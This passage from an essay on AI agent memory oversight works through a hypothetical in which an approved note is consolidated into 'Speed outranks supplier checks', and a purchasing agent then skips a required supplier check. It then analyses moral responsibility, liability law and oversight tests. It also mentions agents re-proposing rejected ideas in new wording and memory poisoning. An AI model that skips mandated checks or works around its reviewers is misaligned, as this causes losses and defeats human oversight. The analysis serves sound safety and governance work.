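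That leaves the reviewer with a small part of the role. She helps write the agent's terms one sentence at a time, without seeing the rest. She should answer for the sentence she approved in March, which she can defend because it was accurate and reasonable. She isn't accountable for the July rule, because she had no earlier chance to guard against it.

The company gave the reviewer the duty of keeping harmful goals out of memory, but this didn't by itself give her the opportunity to do so, though a defender of strict answerability could argue that it did. Kiener's argument depends on precautions that a person is able to take, and a job description doesn't provide them. Baum and colleagues also distinguish between a role that someone actually fills and one that exists only on paper. Their account covers only a single person who supervises the agent, not shared or institutional oversight, so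 applying it to the wholesaler extends their view.

A freelancer who runs her own agent chooses the settings, sets the tasks and approves the notes. She holds nearly all the powers of the research-group leader, so it is fair to expect her to answer for more. But *What should AI forget?* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI memory, warns that oversight is hard to sustain if it relies on users to keep reviewing individual memories. She also probably can't change how the software merges them.

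### Two reviewers, one failed order

Suppose a second wholesaler uses the same agent, and its reviewer approves an identical note in March with the same care. Consolidation produces the same July rule and the agent skips the same check, but the seals happen to hold, so nobody opens the log. Only the first reviewer faces an inquiry, even though both did the same thing for the same reasons.

Philosophers call this moral luck, where things outside a person's control affect how others judge her. One response is that luck shouldn't change the judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman holds that the consequences of a wrong decision add nothing to a person's blameworthiness, even if she foresaw them. On this view, two careful reviewers are equally blameless and two careless ones deserve the same criticism,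 whatever the outcome. The company where nothing went wrong has just as much reason to want to know that its reviewer was careless.

Many people will feel that only the first reviewer has something to answer for. Strict answerability can explain that feeling without treating her as more at fault. Harm occurred in her case, so she has to explain it, but her explanation is as good as the second reviewer's would have been. Baum and colleagues say that their approach also blocks the tempting mistake of moving from "her agenda happened not to cover this" to "her agenda was inadequate". Investigators who already know about the failed seals could easily make the same mistake about the March note.

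They accept that some bad luck comes with any role. That seems fair for a director who chose to use the agent and can change how it works, but it is less fair for a clerk whose manager assigned her a review queue. She also faces far more of this bad luck than most people because she makes so many decisions.

### The case for naming someone

A defender of approval gates can argue that nobody will answer for an entry with no name on it. The director can blame the developer, the developer can blame the director's settings, and both can blame the agent. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this "the problem of many hands" in 1996. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, think AI agents make the problem worse, and write that when something goes wrong, "the failure is everyone's and no one's". Naming a person in advance gives her a reason to be careful and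 gives an injured customer someone to ask.

This is a serious argument, and "the whole system failed" is a poor reply because a customer can't question a whole system. But the argument supports naming the director more than naming the reviewer. Medsker and Virmani complain that calling a system "autonomous" hides the human decisions behind it, such as who set its permissions and who authorised its use. The reviewer did neither. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), a paper on how people talk about AI agents, proposes placing responsibility entirely on the people who configure how an agent operates. If the company names the reviewer instead, it satisfies the demand for a name but lets those people avoid responsibility, which naming someone was supposed to prevent.

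The director has the power to find out what consolidation has changed, though he may know less about the March note than the reviewer does. He can ask for a report, give reviewers more time or switch the agent off. Someone could object that he is too far from the details and would be a crumple zone as well, but if he does none of these things, his ignorance is a choice in a way that hers was not.

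The director should be the first to answer to the bottling company, but the reviewer's name is still worth recording because only she can tell him what she took "favour speed" to mean in March. By August, consolidation has rewritten the note twice, and her recollection may be the only account left of what the company had agreed to.

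## Who is legally liable for a goal that a reviewer approved?

The director can explain to the bottling company why the seals failed, but the company also wants its $400,000 back. In October 2026, Darapaneni and colleagues noted that no court had yet divided responsibility between the company an AI agent works for and the person who reviews what the agent proposes. In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential gaps in the law on agents, especially where it concerns the companies that develop the models.

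The closest legal decisions did not involve a reviewer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that requires human approval has a better-sounding argument, because it can point to a person who approved the goal.

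How well that argument works depends mostly on who the reviewer is. The law would treat an employee, an outside contractor and a user who approves her own agent's notes very differently, even if they all made the same mistake with the same note.

The bottling company may be able to claim its losses without mentioning the reviewer. Under US sales law, a merchant normally promises that its goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. If they aren't, the buyer can claim losses the seller had reason to foresee, and doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The wholesaler sold the seals, so it could be liable for those losses even if its reviewer, director and software made no errors.

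Sales contracts often cap or exclude this kind of claim, however, which gives the customer a reason to argue negligence or look for other defendants. Many US courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, but the divisions of fault below assume a court that allows them.

### An employee who approves

Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonably careful person would have taken. Under the US rule, as Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm and was closely enough connected to it, and that there was a loss.

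The careful reviewer described earlier would probably be found not to have breached any duty. The reviewer who approved "favour speed" without reading it did breach her duty, if she owed the customer one, but she has a good argument that the breach did not cause the harm, because reading the note would not have changed her decision. The claim is much stronger against a reviewer who was shown "Speed outranks supplier checks" and approved it without reading it, and the sums that follow are for her case.

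If she is an employee, her employer may also be liable for her negligence, even if it did nothing wrong itself. This is called vicarious liability, and it depends mainly on whether she was acting within the scope of her employment. In Pennsylvania, for example, courts ask whether the act was the kind of thing she was hired to do, whether she did it roughly within her authorised hours and place of work, and whether she did it at least partly to serve her employer. Approving notes from a queue at her desk easily meets that test.

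A large sum of money can depend on this rule, as it did in *Spencer, K. v. Johnson C* (2021), a Superior Court of Pennsylvania case about a car accident. A small labour union gave one of its organisers, Tina Johnson, a company car because she was on call around the clock. In October 2014 her husband, who was drunk and had not held a valid licence since 1989, moved the car during a family visit and hit Keith Spencer on a pedestrian crossing. Spencer suffered permanent brain injuries.

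The jury found all three defendants negligent. It assigned 36% of the liability to the husband, 19% to Johnson and 45% to the union, and awarded Spencer almost $13 million. Under a Pennsylvania statute, defendants normally pay only their own percentage, but a claimant can collect the whole award from a defendant with at least 60% of the liability. The trial judge held the union liable for only its own 45%, about $5.8 million before interest. The appeal court added Johnson's 19% because the union, as her employer, was liable for her negligence. This raised the union's share to 64%, so Spencer could collect the whole award from it.

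Johnson was in a position a little like a memory reviewer's, because she wasn't driving and was negligent in what she let someone else do. The union's 45% is just as relevant to a deployer. The union had no written policy on who could drive its cars, and when a lawyer asked its manager how she would know if a non-employee was driving one, she answered, "We wouldn't know." The wholesaler's director would have to give much the same answer if asked what consolidation did to the March note.

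The decision has some weaknesses as a guide. The jury was never asked whether Johnson was acting as an employee that evening, and the judges resolved the doubt in Spencer's favour because the union had not requested the question. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court has since agreed, in another case, to consider whether courts can impose vicarious liability without a finding against an individual. If it decides they can't, an injured customer would have more reason to name the reviewer as a defendant, because holding her employer vicariously liable would require a finding against her. The customer could still sue the company for its own negligence without naming an individual.

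### Dividing the $400,000

Say a jury puts 20% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the deployer and 50% on the reviewer. These shares are invented, and the reviewer's is deliberately high. With proportionate liability, where each defendant pays only for its own share, the bill depends on whether she is on the payroll:

| Party | Share of fault | Amount owed if the reviewer is an employee | Amount owed if she is an independent contractor |
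|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20% | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Deployer | 30% | $320,000 | $120,000 |
| Reviewer | 50% | $200,000, already counted in the deployer's total | $200,000 |

In the employee column, the deployer owes $120,000 for its own fault and $200,000 for the reviewer's. Its lawyers would gain nothing by persuading the jury that the mistake was hers, because the deployer would still owe $320,000 if the jury moved all of its 30% to her, or all of her 50% to it. An employee's approval therefore doesn't protect the company from liability to its customer, though it may well affect what happens to the employee at work afterwards.

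Other states would let the customer collect more from the deployer. Under joint and several liability, an injured party can collect the full amount from any one defendant, and the defendants must then divide it among themselves. Under Pennsylvania's 60% rule, the deployer would also owe the whole $400,000, because it answers for 80% of the fault.

The deployer's own 30% needs a separate legal basis, and there are several candidates. In *Spencer*, the Superior Court of Pennsylvania quoted an older statement of agency law under which a business can be liable for failing to make proper rules, for poor supervision, or for using improper people or "instrumentalities" in risky work. An agent that can place orders without the required checks seems a fair example of an improper instrumentality, although the rule's drafters weren't thinking of software in 1958.

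*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) discusses a similar idea, negligent hiring, in which a principal is liable for choosing an agent that was likely to cause harm and putting it in a position to do so. The paper also considers vicarious liability, under which a principal can be liable even when an agent departs from its instructions, as long as the principal could have controlled the agent, even if it didn't. If courts applied that rule to AI, the wholesaler could not use its purchasing manual as a defence. But a legal agency relationship also requires the agent's consent, and software has no legal capacity to consent. A negligence claim against the company itself avoids that problem.

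### Can the employer make her pay?

Vicarious liability doesn't cancel the employee's own liability. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania wrote that Johnson and the union remained jointly and severally liable, so Johnson could legally have been required to pay the entire award even though she had 19% of the fault. Customers usually pursue the employer anyway, because it has the money and the insurance.

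The employer could then try to recover from the reviewer what it paid. The best-known example is the English case *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), in which a lorry driver had injured his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father and then sued the son in the company's name. The House of Lords held that the son had to repay the money because he had broken his duty to his employer to drive carefully. The result was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

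American common law recognises similar claims, but other rules have the opposite effect. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that a principal must cover the legal costs its agent incurs for acts within the agent's authority. "Agent" here has its older meaning of someone who acts for another, which includes an employee. Approving notes is within the authority the wholesaler gave its reviewer. A California statute goes further and requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs.

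Suing a clerk for $200,000 would rarely be worth the legal fees. A reviewer has more reason to worry about being fired or getting a bad reference. After the accident in Philadelphia, the union suspended Johnson for two weeks and took away her company car, although it was also punishing her for concealing what had happened. An employer usually doesn't have to prove causation or divide the fault by percentage to discipline a reviewer, so the protections a reviewer has in a negligence case may not help much.

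### An outside contractor

A business that hires an independent contractor generally isn't liable for the contractor's negligence, which is why the second column of the table is so different. If the wholesaler pays a freelancer to review notes, it owes $120,000 instead of $320,000, and the bottling company has to collect the other $200,000 from the freelancer, who may not have it.

The approval now protects the company a great deal and gives deployers a reason to have freelancers review memory instead of employees. That would be a bad reason to choose a reviewer, because a freelancer may know less about the business than someone in operations and have less access to the session a memory entry came from.

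This would not always work. Courts look at how the parties work together, whatever their contract calls the relationship, so a freelancer who works fixed hours from the wholesaler's queue, under its detailed instructions, could legally be an employee. The customer can also argue that the wholesaler was negligent to give one freelancer 300 entries a day, and a jury that agreed might assign the wholesaler far more than 30% of the fault. If the contractor is an outsourcing firm whose staff do the reviewing, vicarious liability falls on that firm, which is more likely than a freelancer to be insured. The firm's contract with the deployer will often determine who finally pays.

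In Pennsylvania, the alternative reasoning in *Spencer* could remove the advantage. The judges said they would have held the union liable for the full amount even without vicarious liability, because they read the statute on percentages as applying only when the injured person's own negligence is at issue. Neither Spencer nor the bottling company had done anything wrong. On that reading, a deployer with 30% of the fault could still owe the full $400,000.

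Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow change to the law that would have a similar effect. Anyone who deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care would be jointly and severally liable, which would protect victims when one defendant can't pay. This would help the bottling company, but because it covers anyone who "used" the AI carelessly, an individual could end up owing a stranger the full cost of a failure to which a large company had also contributed.

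### A user who approves her own agent's notes

In a variation on these facts, the reviewer is also the person who loses the money. She runs a small parts business, and another company hosts her agent, which makes that company the deployer. She approves "Speed outranks supplier checks" without reading it, the agent buys bad seals, and she loses $400,000. The jury's shares are still 20% for the developer, 30% for the deployer and 50% for her.

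Comparative fault is the division of legal fault among parties by percentage. In its pure form, the court reduces the claimant's recovery by her share of the fault. Many states also set a cut-off. Some bar her from recovering anything once her share reaches 50%, and others only when it exceeds 50%. A few states keep an older rule, contributory negligence, under which any fault on her part bars her claim.

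| Her share of the fault | Pure comparative fault (as in California) | Barred at 50% (as in Colorado) | Barred above 50% (as in Pennsylvania) | Contributory negligence (as in Maryland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $396,000 | $396,000 | $396,000 | $0 |
| 49% | $204,000 | $204,000 | $204,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |
| 51% | $196,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In Colorado, going from 49% to 50% of the fault would cost her $204,000. Nobody can measure fault that finely. Some of the mock jurors described earlier moved an AI's share of the fault onto its user once they learned that the AI couldn't bear any, and a shift of a few points could decide the case.

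Her approval therefore helps the companies much more than an employee's approval would. They can show the jury a log in which she accepted the sentence that caused the loss. But if the jury finds that she took reasonable care, the percentages don't matter. If the note had been "favour speed", she could argue that any sensible business owner would have approved it and that her share should be zero.

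*Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a way to divide liability for harm caused by agents, suggests that a user wouldn't be safer leaving the approval gate off, even though there would then be no log of her decisions. In its example, an agent allegedly turns criticism into an attack on someone's reputation and publishes it without human review. The case for holding the operator liable is stronger if the operator knowingly gave the agent more freedom or ignored warning signs. A user who switched review off knowingly gave the agent more freedom, so the companies could fault her for that too.

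But many users never make that choice. On Hermes Agent the gate is off by default, and it would be harsh to say that a user who left it off knowingly granted the agent autonomy. *Acting with AI* also says that a developer or deployer may bear the main liability if its system allowed harmful publication without review gates or detailed permissions. By the same reasoning, a company that sells a purchasing agent with no way to enforce a supplier check has a weak case for blaming the customer.

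### Contract terms that assign agent errors to customers

Contracts, or terms of service that one party has accepted, often assign liability before anything goes wrong. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) compares what software companies tell customers about their agents with what they put in their legal terms. GitHub, which hosts software projects, says its coding agent can propose changes but can't approve or merge them, so a person has to review its work. GitHub's terms for its generative AI services make customers "solely responsible for any application or agent" they create with those services. That clause covers agents customers build, while the terms describe only the output of GitHub's own coding agent.

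A clause like this can matter a lot between a developer and a deployer. If the wholesaler had built its agent under similar terms, the developer would rely on them to avoid paying its $80,000 or to get it back. But the bottling company never agreed to those terms, so they can't stop it from suing the developer. An approval gate adds little, since the clause already makes the customer responsible for the agent whether or not anyone reviewed its notes.

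Other contracts don't address the question. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name* (Vogel, 2026) describes a simulated crisis that Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, ran for executives who develop and deploy agents. The invented company's vendor contracts didn't specify who was accountable for an agent's mistakes, and people had assumed that somebody was responsible for oversight but hadn't assigned it to anyone.

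In October 2026, the US banks Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan made their terms much more explicit and moved to limit what outside agents can do in consumer accounts. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America wanted a human to approve any money leaving an account and planned to keep its limits while it worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises.

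In November more banks changed their terms. Inteligencia (2026), in *AI Agent Liability*, summarises a TechCrunch report on Citi, PNC and Citizens. Under Citi's terms, customers who give an outside agent access are responsible for what it does, even if someone hacks it. Citi's own agents are exempt, so whether a customer pays for a mistake could depend on whose software made it. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, told readers they were on their own, and Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) carried a similar warning.

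Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), which took effect on 24 November, is a little more guarded than those headlines. Requests that reach the bank through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and customers are responsible for managing the tool's access. The word "may" leaves the bank some room to decide otherwise in a particular case. The bank can also block some tools.

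Under the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer who appoints another person as a delegate authorises all of that person's transactions, including ones the customer "did not want or intend", and is solely responsible for them unless the law forbids it. The new clause on AI tools seems to extend this approach, but a human delegate can usually explain a strange transfer, and the customer can sue a careless delegate.

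Federal law may limit such terms. It caps what a consumer can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, and a bank's contract can't waive the cap. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave her login to the person who made it, unless she has told the bank that he may no longer use it. How that rule applies to software is unsettled. The cap covers only consumer accounts, so the owner of the parts business couldn't rely on it for her business account.

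None of these bank terms depends on whether the customer approved the agent's memory. If the memory says "keep spare cash where it earns the most" and the agent locks away money she needs for her tax bill, the bank will treat the transfer as hers, whether she approved that note or the agent wrote it without asking. Her approval matters only if she seeks compensation from the agent's developer, when it is likely to count against her.

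### The developer under the EU's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of harm caused by their defective products, even if they took all reasonable care. It treats software as a product, so an agent's developer can be a manufacturer. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

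A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider, among other factors, the effect of a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

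An agent that rewrites its own notes every month seems to fit this well. A developer could correctly object that the model never changes, only the text it reads does. But the rule on safety is about what people are entitled to expect, and a person who bought the agent in March and got different behaviour in August would find that distinction hard to care about. Courts haven't had a chance to decide the point.

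Manufacturers normally escape liability if the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence when the defect comes from software, updates or a related digital service that is still under their control. Consolidation that runs on a developer's own servers, as Anthropic's dreams do, would probably count as under the developer's control. An agent that runs on the user's computer with settings the user chose is a harder case. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity.

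Article 13's rules on shared fault treat reviewers differently depending on whether they are the ones injured. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person, or someone she is responsible for, was also at fault.

Suppose the wholesaler's seals had let cleaning fluid into the drinks and a customer had fallen ill. If the customer could show that a defect in the agent caused this, the developer couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the employee who approved the note, because she is a third party. The developer might later be able to claim a contribution from the wholesaler under national law, but that wouldn't delay the customer's compensation. But if a man who uses a home agent to manage his medicines approves a note telling it to skip interaction warnings, and he himself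 falls ill, the developer can cite his approval in its defence.

The directive forbids the developer from using contract terms to escape a claim by the injured person. A "solely responsible" clause would therefore not affect a claim by the man with the medicines, although the court could still consider his fault.

The directive is strict, but it wouldn't help the bottling company. Only natural persons can claim under it, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A company therefore can't use it to claim for lost production. Most office agents will cause financial losses of this sort, for which European customers still have to rely on contracts and national rules on fault. The EU AI Act's separate duties on human oversight don't set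 out who compensates whom.

The directive makes evidence easier to get. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant material, and if the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume a defect until the manufacturer disproves it. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. Someone trying to trace a July rule back to a March note would have good reason to ask for this presumption.

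### State and federal rules in the United States

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has stopped defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Vogel mentions the rule, without giving its number, as a sign that the law is moving towards clear responsibility for what agents do.

The bill would take away the wholesaler's simplest defence, that the agent decided by itself to skip the supplier check. A defendant can still bring evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the comparative fault of other people. This means a developer can still blame the person who approved the agent's note.

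The bill therefore has both benefits and drawbacks for reviewers. It is meant to keep companies from avoiding liability by blaming their software, and it should do that when the only humans involved work for the company. But when the reviewer is a customer or a freelancer, the company can still blame her even though it can no longer blame the software. The court must then decide whether she was really careless, and she would be wise to show the jury the full history of the entry.

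Colorado has a rule on this kind of division, but it applies to few cases. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the state's 2026 law, which replaced an earlier act on AI, covers cases under the state's antidiscrimination law in which automated technology materially influenced an important decision about someone. Courts must allocate fault in these cases between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The rule would probably apply if a reviewer approved the memory entry "applicants with gaps in their work history rarely stay long" and a hiring agent then rejected mothers returning to work, but it wouldn't apply to the example of the seals.

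The rule divides fault between two kinds of company and doesn't mention reviewers separately. An employed reviewer's mistake would presumably count as part of the deployer's fault, for the same reason that Johnson's counted as the union's. The reviewer's approval might still affect how fault is split between the companies. A developer could argue that the deployer had someone to catch the bad note, and the deployer could reply that the developer's software gave her no way to see what was wrong with it.

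The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, can act against companies that mislead their customers. It doesn't divide losses between a wholesaler and a bottling company, but its powers are relevant to how companies advertise approval gates. A developer that promised "nothing enters memory without your approval" would be taking a risk if a background process could rewrite approved entries unseen. The gate would then expose the company to liability, and the user's approval of an earlier wording would help show that the promise was false.

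Vogel reports that Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. Recklessness usually means that someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. A working approval gate could help a company show that it took the risk seriously.

### What an approval proves

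Even where a reviewer's approval doesn't change who is liable, a company will want to cite it in court. A deployer that has someone check new memory entries looks more careful than one that lets its agent write them unchecked. In a negligence case, that could reduce the deployer's share of the fault. It would be unfair if it never did, since companies should have some legal reason to pay for oversight.

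The value of the evidence depends on whether the gate covered the step that failed. *Acting with AI* breaks its example into stages: the operator sets a broad goal, the agent turns criticism into an attack, and the agent publishes the attack. The paper asks whether a person or company designed or operated a system that could publish false claims without "meaningful review". The wholesaler's case has similar stages, and in the original story a person reviewed only the first, the March note. The approval is good evidence of care in March, but the loss came from the later stages.

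An approval given without judgement may prove even less. EU data protection law gives people some protection against important decisions that a computer alone makes about them. Darapaneni and colleagues read the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *SCHUFA* as treating a credit score as the decision itself, because the lender adopted it without doing more. They argue that, likewise, whoever is responsible for a recommendation should also be responsible for the decision when someone adopts it without judgement. This is an ethical argument, and no court has applied it to a memory reviewer. It would still be awkward for a company whose logs show that its reviewer approved 40 entries in one click.

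The logs can help her as well. Her lawyer could use them to show how many entries she had that day, how long each one was on her screen, and that she never saw the July wording. This works only if the wholesaler kept them. In EqualAI's simulated crisis, the audit trails were too sparse to reconstruct what the agent had done. If the wholesaler can produce a name and a date for the March note but nothing for July, the bottling company's lawyer will want to know why it recorded its clerk's work so much more carefully than its software's.

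## What would make memory review real oversight?

The bottling company's lawyer can't ask how the wholesaler reviewed its agent's notes until the seals have failed. An auditor, an insurer or a cautious customer could have asked in March. They shouldn't accept "a person approves every entry" as a sufficient answer because, as Gaube and colleagues warn, badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

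### Six tests

An outsider could apply six tests to a memory reviewer's job. The table compares them with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. *Article 14* covers how developers design these systems, and *Article 26* covers deployers. The text of Article 14 is from artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the text of Article 26 is from the European Commission's site.

| Test | What an outsider could check | Closest rule in the Act |
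|---|---|---|
| Time | How many entries she gets each day and how long each is on her screen | "Necessary support" (Article 26) |
| Evidence | Whether she can open the session behind an entry and see what the entry might conflict with | Being able to interpret the system's output correctly (Article 14) |
| Competence | Whether she can explain what happens to an entry after she approves it | Competence and training (Article 26), understanding the system's limits (Article 14) |
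| Authority | Whether she can reject an entry without anyone's signature | Authority (Article 26), power to override or reverse output (Article 14) |
| Personal cost | Whether rejections count against her in targets or appraisals | None |
| Effect | Whether ideas she rejected last month have come back in new words | Monitoring the system and reporting risks (Article 26) |

An outsider needs records to check whether oversight is real, because job titles prove little. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of human oversight. A chart would show that the wholesaler has a reviewer, but not how many entries she handles.

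Of the tests, the Act best covers competence and authority. A deployer would have to interpret "necessary support" to include time for review, and neither article addresses the personal consequences of rejecting an entry. A reviewer can have full formal authority and still approve doubtful entries because her colleagues complain whenever she blocks one. An outsider could check for this pressure by asking her what happened the last time she rejected a note that the sales team wanted.

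The test of effect, which is easy to overlook, requires someone to act on the reviewer's rejections, for example by correcting the agent's instructions. After a rejection, the agent may propose the same idea again in new words. If a reviewer has an 80% chance of rejecting each version, and her decisions are independent, there is a 79% chance that she will approve at least one of seven versions.

### When the EU duties apply

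Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed both until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It isn't clear whether months of memory consolidation would count as a significant design change.

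Many agents with memory won't have to meet these duties because they aren't high-risk systems. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* contrasts an agent that summarises internal documents, which may have few duties, with one that screens job applicants. An agent that orders machine parts is closer to the summariser.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would expand the high-risk group to include any system whose developer presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The guidelines aren't final and won't be binding. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement has no effect on classification under the draft, so a company couldn't avoid the high-risk duties by adding a reviewer.

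Even where Article 14 applies, it may do little about a long queue. It requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but a reviewer who is aware of the bias can still have too little time for each entry. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

### Reviewing only high-risk entries

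AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that sending every agent action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. It recommends letting agents read data freely, having one person approve low-risk changes, and setting stricter rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Fixed rules should sort actions by risk, because text that manipulates an agent could also cause a language model to misclassify a request as low-risk.

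AWS wrote this for actions, and memory entries are harder to sort. A payment is easy to recognise, but an entry like "favour speed" looks as harmless as a note about someone's time zone. An entry's label isn't a reliable guide either, because in memorywire the agent supplies it. One crude rule would be to review any entry that contains words like "favour", "always" or "skip" and that an agent with spending power can read.

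If rules select which entries are reviewed, some harmful entries will bypass review. Suppose the rules select 30 of 300 daily entries, and those 30 include 80% of the harmful ones. The reviewer now has 16 minutes for each, but she never sees the other 20% of harmful entries. If she used to catch half of all harmful entries, she must now catch 62.5% of those she sees to catch as many as before. If she used to catch 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, she must now catch 17%.

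AWS also advises deployers to limit standing approvals, which let later requests through once a person has approved a pattern. It recommends that each approval cover only a specific command or resource, with stricter limits for high-risk operations. Limiting memorywire's learning option this way would be difficult because it's hard to tell which future sentences match an approved one.

If no reviewer responds in time, AWS recommends blocking the operation in most cases. Blocking a memory write usually does little harm, since the agent carries on without the note.

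### Showing sources and conflicts

A reviewer can't tell whether an entry conflicts with rules she doesn't see. In *Semantic Commit*, Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a tool, SemanticCommit, that looks for such conflicts. When someone adds information to a list such as an agent's memory, the tool marks existing items that may conflict with the addition, in red if they need attention and in pink if the conflict is ambiguous. It also explains each conflict, and the person decides whether to revise, delete or keep the item.

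Twelve people tried both SemanticCommit and ChatGPT Canvas, a document editor with a built-in chatbot. With each tool, they had to add three pieces of information to a 30-item list. They made more edits with SemanticCommit (5.83 per task, compared with 3.5) and felt more in control. They also took longer (5 minutes 41 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 7 seconds) but did not report a significantly heavier workload. Finding conflicts entirely by hand would be much slower, since carefully checking one new item could take the researchers ten minutes when they prepared their test lists.

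The study is small, and most of its participants used AI tools every day. It measured how people worked and how they felt, but did not score the finished lists for accuracy. The two tools also differ in several ways, so the conflict check may not explain all of the difference in results. Participants added information they were given, so none of them had to judge an agent's proposal or find a harmful one.

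Some participants also relied too much on the tools. Five skipped parts of the list that SemanticCommit had not flagged. Canvas failed to find any conflict in 18 cases, and in half of them the participant accepted the result without checking further. A tool that misses a conflict could therefore make a reviewer less careful. Vaithilingam and colleagues designed SemanticCommit to miss as few conflicts as possible, so users have more false alarms to clear.

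At the wholesaler, a conflict check would have helped only if it had covered the purchasing manual. It might then have marked the rule on supplier checks in pink, and the reviewer could have added the missing limit to "favour speed".

Showing where an entry came from is simpler, since the software mainly has to keep a link to the session that produced it. AWS suggests giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, with the key factors highlighted. But Liu and Zhao found that the cited passages are often incomplete, so a reviewer with sources still needs time to look further.

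### Expiry dates

An agent using memorywire can give an entry an expiry date. Deployers can also set rules that remove entries by age, type, the agent's confidence in them, or how recently it recalled them. The confidence and recall rules won't remove an entrenched goal, because the software records full confidence by default and the agent recalls the goal constantly.

If the memory entry "favour speed" had expired at the end of April, the agent would have had to propose it again, and the reviewer could have asked whether deliveries were still late. Consolidation could keep the idea past its expiry date by moving it into a new entry without one, so a merged entry should take the earliest expiry date among its sources.

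The drawback is that useful notes expire too, and someone has to approve them again. Mistakes can also have drastic effects, because on three of the five storage systems that Munirathinam connected to memorywire, an expiry rule with no conditions applies to every entry. He hasn't tested whether expiry stops goals from becoming entrenched.

### Re-review after consolidation

Whenever consolidation rewrote an entry, the wholesaler could have sent the new version back to the reviewer, next to the wording she had approved. In May she would have seen that the note no longer included the reason. In July she would have seen "Speed outranks supplier checks", which anyone in operations should easily recognize as wrong.

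Reviewers need to see exactly what changed. In the study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, Canvas replaced or heavily rewrote the whole list eight times, and the researchers told participants to restore an earlier version. One participant worried that a Canvas user might "never notice the mistake the AI tool made".

If monthly consolidation rewrites 200 entries, a reviewer who handles 300 a day needs an extra two-thirds of a day each month to re-review them. That time seems worthwhile, given how often consolidation gave claims undue authority in Zhan and colleagues' experiments.

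### Planted test entries

A deployer can plant harmful entries among those a reviewer checks and measure how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic used this method when it put a dangerous command into its testers' sessions, and airports use it when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A deployer might plant a false note that invoices under $5,000 don't need a purchase order. If the reviewer approves it, the software records a miss and removes the note before any agent can read it.

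Twenty planted notes a month add about one decision per working day, but a single month's result is imprecise. If the reviewer catches 10 of the 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. If she catches 120 of 240 over a year, the range narrows to roughly 44% to 56%.

This method tests only for the kinds of fault that somebody thinks to plant. Nobody would have planted "favour speed", because it was accurate and sensible, so a high catch rate is weak evidence that a reviewer would stop similar entries. Planted notes also deceive staff, who should at least know that tests take place.

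### Undoing an approval

By August the wholesaler knew much more about its March note than the reviewer could have known when she approved it. Being able to undo an approval matters as much as the approval itself, because people can then act on what they learn later.

Deleting a harmful entry usually works once someone has found it. In *MemPoison* (2026), researchers deleted the entry they had planted and ran the agents again, and more than 90% of the responses it had corrupted became clean.

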